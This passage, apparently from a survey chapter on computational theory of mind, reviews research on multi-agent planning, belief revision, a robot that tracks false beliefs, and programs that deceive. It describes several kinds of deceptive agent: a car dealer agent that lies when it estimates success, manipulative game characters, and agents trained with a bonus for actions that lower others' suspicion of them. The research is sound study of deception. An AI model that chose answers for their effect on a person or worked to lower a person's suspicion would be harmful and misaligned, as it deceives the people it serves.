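A planner that keeps full Kripke models can still save work by trying the most promising ones first. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, trained graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, to estimate how many actions separate a Kripke model from the goal. The training data came from searches in which the planner recorded each model's distance to the nearest goal. The trained planner adds this estimate to the number of actions already taken to reach each model, and expands the model with the lowest total.

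They compared this with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones. The test set had 66 new problems from six standard domains, with a time limit of ten minutes. The table uses the paper's abbreviations for the domains and averages the number of models expanded over the middle half of the problems that both methods solved.

| Domain | Solved with network | Solved breadth-first | Models expanded with network | Models expanded breadth-first |
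|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 |
| CC | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 |
| CB | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 |
| GR | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 |
| SC | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 |
| SR | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 |

The network cut the number of models expanded by almost three quarters overall, but the planner solved two fewer problems. The planner took about 1.0 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 for breadth-first search, because evaluating the network takes time. Briglia and colleagues expect to reduce this time by evaluating many models at once.

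The network helped little in AL, where the problems differ only in how deeply they nest beliefs. A version trained on only two domains, CC and GR, solved 64 of 75 problems, while the best of four older heuristics solved 62. A better search order is useful, but it does not make individual models smaller or an undecidable problem decidable.

### What happens when someone learns they were wrong

Planners usually keep everyone's beliefs in one Kripke model without a plausibility ranking. This is efficient, but it leaves open how the model should change when someone discovers a lie. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, propose standards that any method should meet. They adapt the AGM postulates of 1985, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, which describe how a single rational agent revises its beliefs. When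 agent a comes to believe a plain statement φ, the adapted postulates require, among other things, that:

- a believes φ afterwards;
- if φ did not contradict a's beliefs, a adds it and its consequences, and everyone keeps their old beliefs about plain facts;
- if φ is consistent, a's beliefs are consistent afterwards and nobody else's become inconsistent.

Even adding a compatible belief enlarges the model. The method keeps the old model for the other agents, copies it for agent a and adds a new actual world, so n worlds become 2n + 1. Starting from two worlds, ten such additions produce 3,071 worlds, unless the program deletes those it does not need.

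Thielscher and Son prove that a method called full-meet revision satisfies all their AGM postulates. If the new belief is compatible with the agent's old ones, the method simply adds it. Otherwise it replaces the whole model with one in which nobody believes anything except logical truths, and adds the new belief to that. If Bob believed that the shop was open and learns that it is shut, Ann loses all her beliefs about plain facts and comes to believe that Bob has no opinion about the shop. Thielscher and Son consider the method too drastic for practical use, so the postulates are too weak to guarantee a sensible result.

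Thielscher and Son also adapt postulates for repeated revision. One of these, DP2, applies directly to a lie that someone later exposes. It requires that if an agent comes to believe something and then learns the opposite, everyone's beliefs about plain facts are the same as if the first belief had never arisen. Full-meet revision violates DP2. If Bob is undecided about whether the shop is open and learns that it is shut, he adds this to his beliefs. But if Ann has already convinced him with a lie that the shop is open, the same news contradicts what he believes, and full-meet revision erases everyone else's beliefs as well. They then develop a less drastic method based on event models.

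DP2 concerns only beliefs about plain facts. After Bob exposes the lie, he should also stop believing that Ann was sincere, and Ann may need to work out whether he suspects her. A method could satisfy DP2 and still get these nested beliefs wrong.

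## Programs and robots that reason about other agents' beliefs

Epistemic planning is hardest when plans are long or events are elaborate. A program that only has to answer one question from one person has little to search through. Since at least 1990, researchers have written programs that deceive simulated opponents. Others have built a robot that tracks what the people around it believe.

### A car dealer who models his customer

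*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceptive agent, Donald, and his target, Ivan. Both are BDI agents, whose programs work with beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, Donald sells cars and Ivan is thinking of buying a BMW.

| | Donald | Ivan |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs about the car** | It isn't safe, and Ivan shouldn't buy it | None |
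| **General rule** | If a car is safe, it is worth buying | The same |
| **Desire** | That Ivan believes the car is worth buying | To find out whether the car is safe |
| **Beliefs about the other** | Ivan accepts the general rule | Donald knows whether the car is safe |

Ivan asks whether the BMW is safe. The two programs then go through five steps:

1. Donald takes one of his possible answers and adds it to his list of Ivan's beliefs, as if Ivan had already accepted it.
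2. He checks whether "the BMW is worth buying" follows from the list. It follows from "it's safe" together with the rule, but not from "it isn't safe".
3. If an answer leads to the conclusion he wants, he estimates his chance of success.
4. If the estimate is high enough for him, he gives that answer. Otherwise he answers honestly.
5. Ivan decides whether to trust the answer and draws his own conclusion.

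This procedure combines two psychological accounts of theory of mind. According to theory-theory, people have stored beliefs about other minds, like Donald's belief about the rule Ivan accepts. According to simulation theory, people predict others by working through the others' reasoning themselves, as Donald does in the first two steps.

Donald chooses an answer for its effect on Ivan, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose he thought the car was safe but overpriced, and so rejected the general rule himself. The same procedure would then lead him to deceive Ivan with a true answer, much like John's half-truth about his permanent job.

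Sakama and colleagues count only successful attempts as deception. Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve an ulterior goal, so a failed attempt also counts. The ulterior-goal condition excludes very little, because the goal can simply be that the target holds the false belief, according to a later summary in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020). Donald's program represents only the desire that Ivan believes the car is worth buying, not a wish to sell it.

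Sarkadi and colleagues also give three preconditions for a deceptive interaction:

- Ivan lacks some information and is aware that he lacks it.
- Ivan does not yet have the belief that Donald wants him to reach.
- Donald has a model of Ivan's mind.

The first mainly gives Ivan a reason to ask. Sarkadi and colleagues concede that Donald could mislead him by volunteering information Ivan had never thought about. The second excludes deceivers who strengthen a false belief that someone already has. Sarkadi and colleagues defend the third by arguing that without a model of Ivan, Donald could only mislead him by accident. But a salesman may recite a false script because it usually works, with no idea what his customers think of it, and most people would still call him a deceiver.

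### Trust, skill and confidence

Donald's estimate depends on three numbers between 0 and 1. Trust (α) is how far Ivan trusts what Donald tells him. Communicative skill (β) is how well Donald can read that trust. Confidence (γ) is how sure Donald is of his model of Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues take the first two from a theory of human deception called Interpersonal Deception Theory and add the third. The estimate is:

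P(success) = P(trust as read) × P(confidence), where P(trust as read) = P(α) × P(β)

If Donald reads Ivan's trust as 0.8 and his confidence is 0.6, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A reckless Donald lies, because he attempts deception at 0.25 or above, while a cautious Donald tells the truth, because he requires at least 0.75.

In the BMW example, all three numbers are 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.51. Donald is reckless and says the car is safe. Ivan is sceptical, meaning he believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75. His trust is 0.8, so he believes Donald and concludes that he should buy the car. A credulous Ivan would need a trust of only 0.25.

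Because β is at most 1, poor skill can make Donald underestimate Ivan's trust but never overestimate it, whereas real liars often overestimate how much people trust them. A cautious Donald therefore never tells a lie that fails. He lies only if he estimates Ivan's trust to be at least 0.75, and Ivan's actual trust is then at least that high, which is enough even for a sceptic.

The estimate is also not really a probability of success. The numbers and thresholds determine Ivan's response, and the lie about the BMW was certain to work, although Donald put its chances at 0.51. Donald's confidence is also unrelated to his accuracy. A low γ makes him hesitate, but his beliefs about Ivan's reasoning are correct in every case that Sarkadi and colleagues analyse.

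### The customer who believes the opposite

If Ivan doesn't trust an answer, he believes the opposite. Sarkadi and colleagues work through a case in which Donald is cautious, Ivan is sceptical, trust is 0.4, and skill and confidence are both 0.8. Applied to the BMW, these values give Donald an estimate of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26, so he doesn't risk a lie and admits that the car isn't safe. Ivan doesn't trust him, so he concludes that the car is safe and worth buying, which is what Donald wanted.

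Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and consider it their most significant result. They analysed every combination of the two agents' profiles. The table below restates their results, using the fact that the estimate can never exceed Ivan's trust.

| Donald | Ivan | A lie succeeds if | A lie fails if | An honest answer misleads Ivan if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Sceptical | estimate ≥ 0.75 | never | trust < 0.75 |
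| Cautious | Credulous | estimate ≥ 0.75 | never | trust < 0.25 |
| Reckless | Sceptical | estimate ≥ 0.25 and trust ≥ 0.75 | estimate ≥ 0.25 and trust < 0.75 | estimate < 0.25 and trust < 0.75 |
| Reckless | Credulous | estimate ≥ 0.25 | never | trust < 0.25 |

They conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. But the whole last column depends on the rule that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what he is told. If Ivan instead ignored answers he didn't trust, he would remain undecided about the car, and honest answers would never mislead him.

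The rule is hard to defend for most values of trust. If we read trust as the probability that the answer is true, believing the opposite makes sense only when trust is below 0.5. A sceptical Ivan with a trust of 0.7 thinks Donald's warning is probably right, yet believes the car is safe. The rule also works only for questions with two possible answers. If Ivan asked which of three cars was the safest, rejecting Donald's answer would still leave him with two cars to choose from.

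Ivan also ignores what Donald wants. A dealer who admits that his own car is unsafe speaks against his interests, which gives even a suspicious customer a reason to believe him. To reason this way, Ivan would need a model of Donald's desires, but the program gives him only a belief about what Donald knows.

Donald can't exploit Ivan's scepticism on purpose, because he always simulates Ivan as believing the answer. Trust is factored in only later, when it lowers the estimate. To deceive a sceptical Ivan by telling the truth, Donald would have to predict that Ivan will think Donald is lying. This requires second-order theory of mind, which Sarkadi and colleagues leave to future work.

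### Lies and bullshit in the Jason language

Sarkadi and colleagues implemented their agents in Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. Donald's beliefs about Ivan are ordinary entries in Donald's belief base. For example, `believes(ivan, inference(buy(bmw), safe(bmw)))` means that Ivan would infer that he should buy the BMW if he believed it was safe. If Donald believes that Ivan believes P and would infer C from P, a general rule lets Donald conclude that Ivan believes C.

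The program distinguishes Ivan's ignorance about the car's safety from Donald's ignorance about what Ivan thinks. If Donald knows that Ivan has no view, Donald's belief base records that Ivan does not believe the car is safe and does not believe it is unsafe. If Donald has no idea what Ivan thinks, his belief base has no entry on the matter. Donald attempts a lie about safety only in the first case.

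Jason also labels each belief with its source. If Donald tells Ivan that the car is safe, Ivan stores safe(bmw)[source(donald)]. A Kripke model lacks this kind of record. If Ivan later finds out that Donald is a liar, he can look up every belief that came from Donald. Under a further rule, an agent believes whatever it is the source of, so Ivan also concludes that Donald thinks the car is safe.

If Ivan distrusts the answer, he stores ¬safe(bmw) with Donald as its source, although Donald said the opposite. If Donald was lying, this record is right about what Donald believes but wrong about what he said.

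Several of the same researchers had already written a Jason agent that could lie, bullshit and deceive for *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (2018). According to Sarkadi and colleagues, the agent assumed complete certainty about the other agent and did not simulate the other's reasoning to find the best answer. The later program adds simulation and uncertainty, but its programmers still have to set the values of trust, skill and confidence by hand.

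### Earlier deceivers in simulations and games

The idea of combining nested beliefs with deception goes back at least to Klock's *Deceptive robots* (1990), which describes a system that represents an opponent's beliefs with possible worlds. The system ran in a simulation, not on physical robots. Its agents could deceive each other, predict when someone was deceiving them, and revise their beliefs without a user's help when they found an inconsistency. Researchers at Georgia Tech later developed programs for a robot that tries to hide from another robot.

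Games are a natural place to test such agents because many reward players for misleading each other. In *Lie to Me*, Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013) wrote characters for a version of Werewolf in which four victims try to find out which player is secretly the werewolf. Each character models every other character with a simplified copy of its own program, which it updates with whatever the other character can perceive. Copies can contain further copies, so beliefs can be nested to any chosen depth.

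Dias and colleagues compared two werewolves. The first had first-order theory of mind, so it could represent whom the victims suspected. It eliminated victims who suspected it and tried to direct suspicion at others. The second had second-order theory of mind, so it could also represent what the victims thought it believed. It kept a low profile and tried to make the victims believe that it thought as they did. The first werewolf lost all ten of its games, while the second won two out of ten and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average.

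This is weak evidence that a second level helps. If both werewolves were equally good, both victories would still go to the second about 24% of the time. The werewolves differed in strategy as well as depth. Someone could program a werewolf without nested beliefs to avoid suspicious behaviour, but Dias and colleagues did not test one.

In *Practical Specification of Belief Manipulation in Games*, Eger and Martens (2017) tried to make dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) usable for game designers. Their program, Ostari, translates short descriptions of actions into a version of DEL and then computes what every player believes. They demonstrated it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In one run, a player's first card is the red 1. The player still doesn't know this after a hint about the card's colour, but does after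 a second hint, about its rank.

A colour hint takes two lines in Ostari, and the program expands these into a formula with 125 terms. Listing every possible hand would take at least 53,130 terms. Ostari also saves work by computing nested beliefs only when someone asks about them. It can search for a sequence of actions that gives a player a particular belief, and it can represent players who suspect things that never happened, both of which a deceiver needs to do. Eger and Martens only sketch how Ostari would handle deceptive games like Werewolf, or a detective story in which the murderer casts suspicion on someone else.

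Most commercial and experimental games use simpler models of belief. Torres surveys several of these games in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic in Game Design*. In MKULTRA, the player plants false beliefs in characters, who draw conclusions that help the player but don't reflect on what others know. In Talk of the Town, characters spread, invent and misremember information about each other, but do little reasoning with it. Torres argues that DEL would allow characters to lie with a purpose, and later proposed a design for such characters.

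### Aisha and the empty barracks

*An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) defines manipulation games as games whose players pass on information to influence what others do. Players often hide their goals, and much of what they know comes from hearsay.

Each character stores its beliefs in layers, with the most plausible at the top. To find out what a character believes, the program works down the layers and skips any layer that contradicts those above it. If a trusted scout says that the bridge is intact and a drunk says that it has collapsed, the character stores both reports but believes the scout. Each belief also has a source and a time. If the scout turns out to be a traitor, the program can remove his report, and the character then believes the drunk.

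Torres links the layers to a rough scale of probability, and a conclusion gets the value of its least plausible premise. This makes long chains of reasoning look too reliable. For example, a conclusion that depends on ten independent premises, each with a probability of 15/16, also gets 15/16, even though the chance that all ten are true is about 52%.

Characters also have to guess what others want. Torres suggests doing this with goal recognition, in which a program infers the goal that best explains someone's actions. One existing method uses an ordinary planning program to compare how well the observed actions fit an efficient plan for each possible goal. A manipulator can also use goal recognition to choose actions that will lead an observer to infer the wrong goal.

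In Torres's main example, Aisha and Bo Yang are officers under the command of Chinira. Aisha has hidden a magical object in the common room of Bo Yang's squad and wants it back, but someone from the squad is always there. Bo Yang despises Chinira and thinks that she cares only about her own advancement. Events then unfold as follows:

1. Aisha tells Chinira that the whole patrol believes that an approaching enemy squad includes a spirit. She doesn't mention that the story comes from Deepak, who is unreliable.
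2. Chinira believes her, because Aisha's past reports have been accurate. She decides to take her own squad to some ruins to fetch a book with a ritual against the spirit. She asks Aisha to tell Bo Yang to stay in the garrison.
3. Aisha passes on the order. This time she says that it is Deepak who believes in the spirit.
4. Bo Yang doesn't believe Deepak. He concludes that Chinira wants the honour for herself, and he marches out to fight the enemy.
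5. His soldiers leave the barracks for a few days, and Aisha can fetch the object.

Aisha tells Bo Yang nothing false. She relies on his low opinion of Deepak and Chinira, and she has to predict what he will believe about Chinira's goal, which takes second-order theory of mind. Under Leturc and Bonnet's definition, this is strong constructive manipulation, since Bo Yang leaves deliberately and doesn't know Aisha arranged it. He might suspect that someone wants him out of the way, but he believes Aisha is loyal, so he finds other explanations more plausible, and checking would take too long.

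No program has found this plan. Torres wrote the messages, the beliefs and everyone's reactions by hand. The paper says that some of the reasoning, including action planning, has not been implemented. It names candidate algorithms for goal recognition, offers only suggestions for how to place a new report among the layers, and leaves prototypes to later work.

The missing parts are the hardest. To find the plan, Aisha's program would have to search through possible remarks to Chinira, predict which plan each remark would lead her to adopt, and then do the same for Bo Yang. Small errors would matter too, because the barracks would stay full if Bo Yang simply obeyed the order.

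### A robot that keeps track of who saw what

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put Bolander's formalisation of false-belief tasks on a humanoid robot called Pepper. People stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three boxes with lids. They may move the cubes and enter or leave the room as they like. The robot follows what they believe in three stages:

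1. **Perception.** Two cameras beside the robot track faces, body poses, and markers on the cubes and boxes. If a cube disappears into a box while someone is holding it, the program registers that this person has put it there.
2. **Update.** The program turns each such event into an action like those in Bolander's formalisation and updates its Kripke model.
3. **Questions.** Someone asks, for example, "Where does Sally believe the red cube is?" The program looks for a box for which the corresponding formula is true in the model, and the robot says the answer aloud.

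Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials, and the robot identified the false belief correctly in all of them. But in most of the trials, someone had to repeat at least one action because the cameras had missed it, usually when a cube moved too fast. The perfect score therefore measures the robot's reasoning after people had corrected its perception.

Dissing and Bolander also invented a second-order task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, without programming it for the task. The red cube starts in box 1, and A, B and C are in the room. A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves too. C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. The robot ends up with a model of four worlds:

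| World | Where the cube is | A's belief arrow | B's belief arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (the actual world) | box 2 | to w1 | to w2 |
| w1 | box 2 | to itself | to w3 |
| w2 | box 2 | to w3 | to itself |
| w3 | box 1 | to itself | to itself |

A and B are both right about where the cube is, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. For example, A's arrow leads from w0 to w1, and B's leads from w1 to w3, where the cube is in box 1. The robot answered correctly when asked where A believed that B believed the cube was. Earlier robots kept a separate list of beliefs for each person and handled only first-order tasks. Dissing and Bolander believe their robot was the first to pass a higher-order task.

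The robot assumes that people in the same room all see each other and that nobody outside sees in. This makes perception easier, but it rules out the chocolate task, in which John secretly watches Mary through the window. The robot's cameras and rules cannot detect that situation, although the logic can represent it.

Dissing and Bolander overstate the model's accuracy when they write that, apart from perception failures, it provably keeps track of everyone's beliefs correctly. Suppose that Sally wrongly believes the cube is in box 1, comes back and takes it out of box 2. Under the published update rule, this action makes "the cube is in box 2" false and changes no other facts, so Sally's arrow still leads to a world where the cube is in box 1. The robot would therefore say that Sally believes the cube is in box 1 while she is holding it.

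This happens because the model has no belief revision, a limitation that Dissing and Bolander acknowledge in general terms. They suggest plausibility models as a remedy. These would also allow for the robot's own beliefs being wrong, whereas at present it treats its record of events as the truth.

Even so, the robot can already use its model to help people. If someone says they have come for a particular cube, it tells them where the cube is only if they are wrong about its location. It does the same if someone reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube. In a talk about the project, Bolander and Dissing describe a version that also plans. Thomas says he wants two cubes in the same box, and the robot stays silent because he has seen that they already are. When Lasse, who was out of the room, returns and says the same, the robot replies, "It is already true."

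More recent systems must also choose when to speak. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief stops someone from finishing a task. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. Waiting avoids needless remarks, but the robot would act too late to help Hanna, who finds out about the salt by drinking her coffee.

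### What running a program can establish

A proof about DEL covers every model that meets its assumptions, which trials can't do however many are run. But the proof takes the list of events as given, and the robot trials showed that getting that list was the main difficulty. Running a program also shows whether the computation is practical for problems of realistic size. Despite the discouraging results for epistemic planning, the robot updates its model and answers questions in real time, because it follows events as they happen and doesn't have to search for a plan.

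Programming also forces researchers to settle questions that a definition can leave open. The logical definitions of lying do not specify what a hearer does with an answer he distrusts, but Ivan's program must. Once Sarkadi and colleagues had chosen a rule, they could trace its consequences through every combination of profiles, which is how they came across unintended deception. The program shows that this result follows from the rule, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether real customers follow it.

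A scenario with one customer also cannot show that theory of mind helps Donald. A dealer who told everyone that his cars were safe would sell the BMW to Ivan just as easily, without representing anyone's beliefs. A fair test would need customers who reason differently, such as one who wants a safe car and another who assumes that safe cars are slow. Donald would sometimes have to misjudge which kind of customer he was facing, and the test would need a dealer without theory of mind for comparison.

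False-belief tasks have a similar weakness when used to test robots. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) objects that these tasks equate understanding people with inferring their hidden mental states from behaviour alone. In the trials with Pepper, people played set roles, and the robot only had to follow a few kinds of action. A colleague at work could also forget what they had seen, or guess that someone had moved the cube. The robot would get both wrong, because it assumes that people remember everything they saw and that those who leave the room expect nothing to change.

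Cuzzolin (2026) argues in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that a machine should keep updating its models of others from experience. Donald starts with a correct model of how Ivan reasons, so he has nothing to learn about it, and he never finds out whether Ivan believed him. If a lie failed, his program would not lower his confidence, and he would tell the next customer the same lie.

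## Simulations of whether deeper theory of mind helps deceivers

Donald's success with Ivan left open whether theory of mind helps a deceiver. To test this directly, researchers run simulations in which programs with different orders of theory of mind play each other thousands of times, then compare the scores.

### Rock-paper-scissors at five depths

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, social intelligence evolved because it helps individuals deceive and manipulate their rivals. To test it, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, programmed agents of orders 0 to 4 and had them play four competitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, the first three orders reason as follows:

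- **Order 0** expects the opponent to repeat itself. If the opponent has mostly played paper, the agent plays scissors.
- **Order 1** looks at its own past moves. If it has mostly played paper itself, it works out that the opponent expects paper and will play scissors, so it plays rock.
- **Order 2** assumes that the opponent is reasoning at order 1. If the opponent has mostly played paper, it will expect the agent to answer with scissors and will therefore switch to rock. The agent plays paper.

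An agent doesn't know how deeply its opponent reasons, so it learns from experience which of its own orders predicts best. De Weerd and colleagues work through an example with an order 1 agent, whose beliefs are probabilities:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent expects of the opponent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| What it thinks the opponent expects of it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
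| Its combined forecast of the opponent's move | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

1. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Given the second row, the opponent would value rock at −0.4, paper at 0.3 and scissors at 0.1, so the agent predicts paper.
2. The agent has a confidence of 0.9 in its first-order reasoning. It multiplies the first row by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper, which gives the third row.
3. Against this forecast, scissors is worth 0.88, paper 0.03 and rock −0.91. The agent plays scissors. Going by the first row alone, it would have played paper.

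After each game, the agent adjusts the first two rows and its confidence. The learning speed, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest game counts.

### How graded nested beliefs differ from B_i B_j p

The second row of the table is a graded counterpart of B_i B_j p. In a Kripke model, "i believes that j believes that i will play paper" is either true or false. With probabilities, i can exploit an expectation of j's that is too weak to count as a belief, and can adjust its estimate slightly after every game.

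A probability threshold is not enough to recover ordinary beliefs. Suppose the opponent believes whatever it considers at least 60% likely. From the second row, it believes that the agent will not play rock (0.6) and will not play scissors (0.9). But it does not believe that the agent will play paper (0.5), although this follows from the other two beliefs. KD45 does not allow the first two beliefs without the third.

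Kripke models can also express things that these three numbers cannot. The numbers only concern the next move, so they cannot represent, for example, i's uncertainty about whether j has seen a marble being moved. The agent also has only one estimate of the opponent's probabilities, and it can represent doubt about that estimate only through its overall confidence in first-order reasoning.

Graded beliefs suit deceivers who want to lower someone's suspicion gradually. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents for a game in which soldiers don't know who belongs to which team. A red soldier tries to kill a general whom the blue soldiers want to rescue. For each possible action, the red soldier estimates the factor ρ by which the action would multiply another player's belief that it is red:

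ρ = (probability that a red soldier would do this) ÷ (probability that the other player gives to the action overall)

Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that the other soldier is red. Red soldiers would shoot in this situation half the time, and others 5% of the time. The overall probability of shooting is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, so ρ is 0.5 / 0.14, or about 3.6, and seeing the soldier shoot raises suspicion from 20% to 71%. During training, the red soldier receives a bonus proportional to −log ρ, which rewards actions that lower suspicion and penalises those that raise it.

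Agents trained with the bonus deceived others more effectively and performed better in the game. This shows that rewarding deception works, but not how deep a theory of mind deception needs, because Aitchison and colleagues fixed the limit at second order in advance. They chose this limit because of de Weerd and colleagues' 2013 results.

### Where the gains run out

Those results come from rock-paper-scissors and three other games. Elemental rock-paper-scissors has five moves, each of which loses to one other. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five, but each loses to two others, which makes a player's best reply harder to predict. In Limited Bidding, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids a different one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round.

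A match lasted 20 games, or 50 in Limited Bidding, and de Weerd and colleagues varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. The table shows how an agent fared against an opponent one order below it:

| Orders | Rock-paper-scissors | Elemental version | Lizard-Spock version | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | clear advantage | usually wins, by less | wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
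| 2 against 1 | almost as large an advantage | clear advantage | wins if its learning speed is above 0.7 | wins if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| 3 against 2 | small advantage | small advantage | loses to most fast learners | barely ahead |
| 4 against 3 | the faster learner wins | the faster learner wins | mostly the faster learner wins | no advantage |

Third-order theory of mind adds so little because the opponent becomes erratic. Both agents begin by playing like order 0 agents, notice that first-order predictions are correct, and move up to order 1 and then to order 2. At that point the order 2 opponent's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like an order 0 agent. When the order 3 agent moves down to exploit this, the opponent can predict it again and moves back up. The problem remains in the elemental version, where agents have more moves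 to choose from.

These games test how well agents outguess each other, which is only part of deception. The players send no messages, and a player could draw on average against any opponent by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves helped more than modelling its beliefs. Theory of mind gave agents an advantage that better memory could not provide only in more complex games, such as Limited Bidding.

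### Negotiating with someone whose goal is hidden

Deceivers usually need some cooperation from their victims, and the game Colored Trails comes closer to this. Players move across a board of 25 coloured tiles by handing in chips of matching colours. Each wants to reach a goal tile and may have to trade chips to get there. In *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), two agents take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's goal at the start.

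When two order 0 agents negotiate, each does best individually by refusing to adjust its offers, but if both refuse, the negotiation fails. An agent with first-order theory of mind (order 1) prevents this by taking its partner's goals into account. However, it then makes the compromise itself, so the stubborn order 0 agent gets the larger share, contrary to what one might expect.

Order 2 agents did better than order 1 agents. They sometimes made an offer they expected the partner to reject, because they expected the partner to respond with a counteroffer they wanted. They were steering the partner's choice through the partner's beliefs, although the offer need not be misleading. Against an order 0 partner, however, they did no better than order 1 agents.

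Deeper theory of mind helped more in a three-player version. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) describes a game in which two rivals each make one offer to a third player, who accepts the better one or neither. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points. The agents played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and the reported scores are averages over 5,000 such runs.

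When the board, chips and goals stayed the same from game to game, an order 0 agent gained about 15 points from negotiating with an order 0 rival, and an order 1 agent gained 16.8. When all three changed, the order 0 agent gained nothing and the order 1 agent gained 22. Orders 2 and 3 brought further gains when the rival also had theory of mind, but order 4 did not. *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) had found diminishing returns above order 2 in an earlier version of the game, so the order at which gains stop depends on the game.

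The jump from 0 to 22 points partly reflects how little the order 0 agent can learn. It treats every new board as unrelated to the last, so it never discovers that the third player rejects a demand for all her chips. An agent that learned this rule could do better without theory of mind.

The advantage of deeper theory of mind can also disappear when both rivals have it. With the same board every time, two order 2 rivals gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than two order 0 rivals did. They outbid each other, and the third player's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1. All goals are visible in this version, so the players have nothing to lie about.

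### Agents that can lie about their goals

*The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting* (Brok, 2023) returned to the two-player game with hidden goals and let agents send true or false messages naming a tile as their goal. Lying agents did no better overall than honest ones, and theory of mind helped more than either the ability to lie or the ability to send messages at all.

The game itself may explain this result. A trading partner has to find an offer that helps both sides, and being told a false goal leads them to offer the wrong chips. The liar also keeps revealing evidence of its real goal through its own offers. A used-car dealer has neither problem, since the customer's ignorance of the car's faults does not make the sale harder. Brok suggests looking for more specific conditions in which lying would help the liar, so the result is not a general argument for honesty.

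Brok uses a demanding definition of lying from van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge. The liar must intend the hearer to believe that the two of them commonly believe the statement. Common belief involves infinitely many levels of nested belief, so an agent with finite-order theory of mind can only approximate this intention.

### Which orders survive in a population

An agent can win most of its encounters and still die out, for instance if it is slow. Evolutionary simulations account for this by letting successful strategies spread and displace others.

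The Evolutionary Deception Game, from Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), simulates societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, using different orders of theory of mind. Selection acts on these strategies, and investigators come to dominate deceivers only if they reason one order deeper. If the deceivers catch up, the investigators must go deeper again, a cycle Sarkadi describes as an arms race. Which strategy dominates also depends on population size and on social learning, in which agents adopt strategies from one another.

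The 2013 games suggest that such a race should slow down, because each step up brought a smaller gain than the one before. Results from other simulations vary. De Weerd and colleagues report that in a hide-and-seek game studied by Devaine and colleagues, only agents of the highest available order survived. In a cooperative game from the same work, the population settled at two-thirds order 2 agents and one-third order 1 agents. Franke and Galeazzi found that in randomly generated games, each level of reasoning kept an advantage over the level below, but the simplest agents could sometimes invade a population of deep reasoners.

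*The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population* (Berends, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that deeper theory of mind helps. Agents with theory of mind of orders 0 to 2 had to trade for resources. Those that failed to gather enough died, and copies of randomly chosen agents replaced them, with occasional mutations. Theory of mind helped in individual negotiations, but agents who used it took much longer to reach agreement. They therefore missed their resource targets more often, and theory of mind eventually died out. The same happened when agents could remember their partners and avoid unsuitable ones.

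Berends penalizes agents for the time a negotiation takes, a penalty that the pairwise simulations mostly leave out. Deceivers face the same trade-off between time and gain, since a swindler who sends one crude message to a million people may earn more than one who studies each victim.

### How a deceiver exploits a shallower reasoner

To see why a difference in depth is so hard for a victim to overcome, it helps to look at a more general model. In an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or IPOMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, an agent has probabilities for what the other agent wants and, if it reasons deeply enough, for what the other believes. It can be unsure about someone else's probabilities, so its beliefs are distributions over distributions. After each action it applies Bayes' rule:

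new probability of a type ∝ probability that this type would act this way × old probability of the type

A "type" combines preferences and beliefs, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent then chooses actions by their expected long-term payoff, including how they affect what the other agent will later believe and do.

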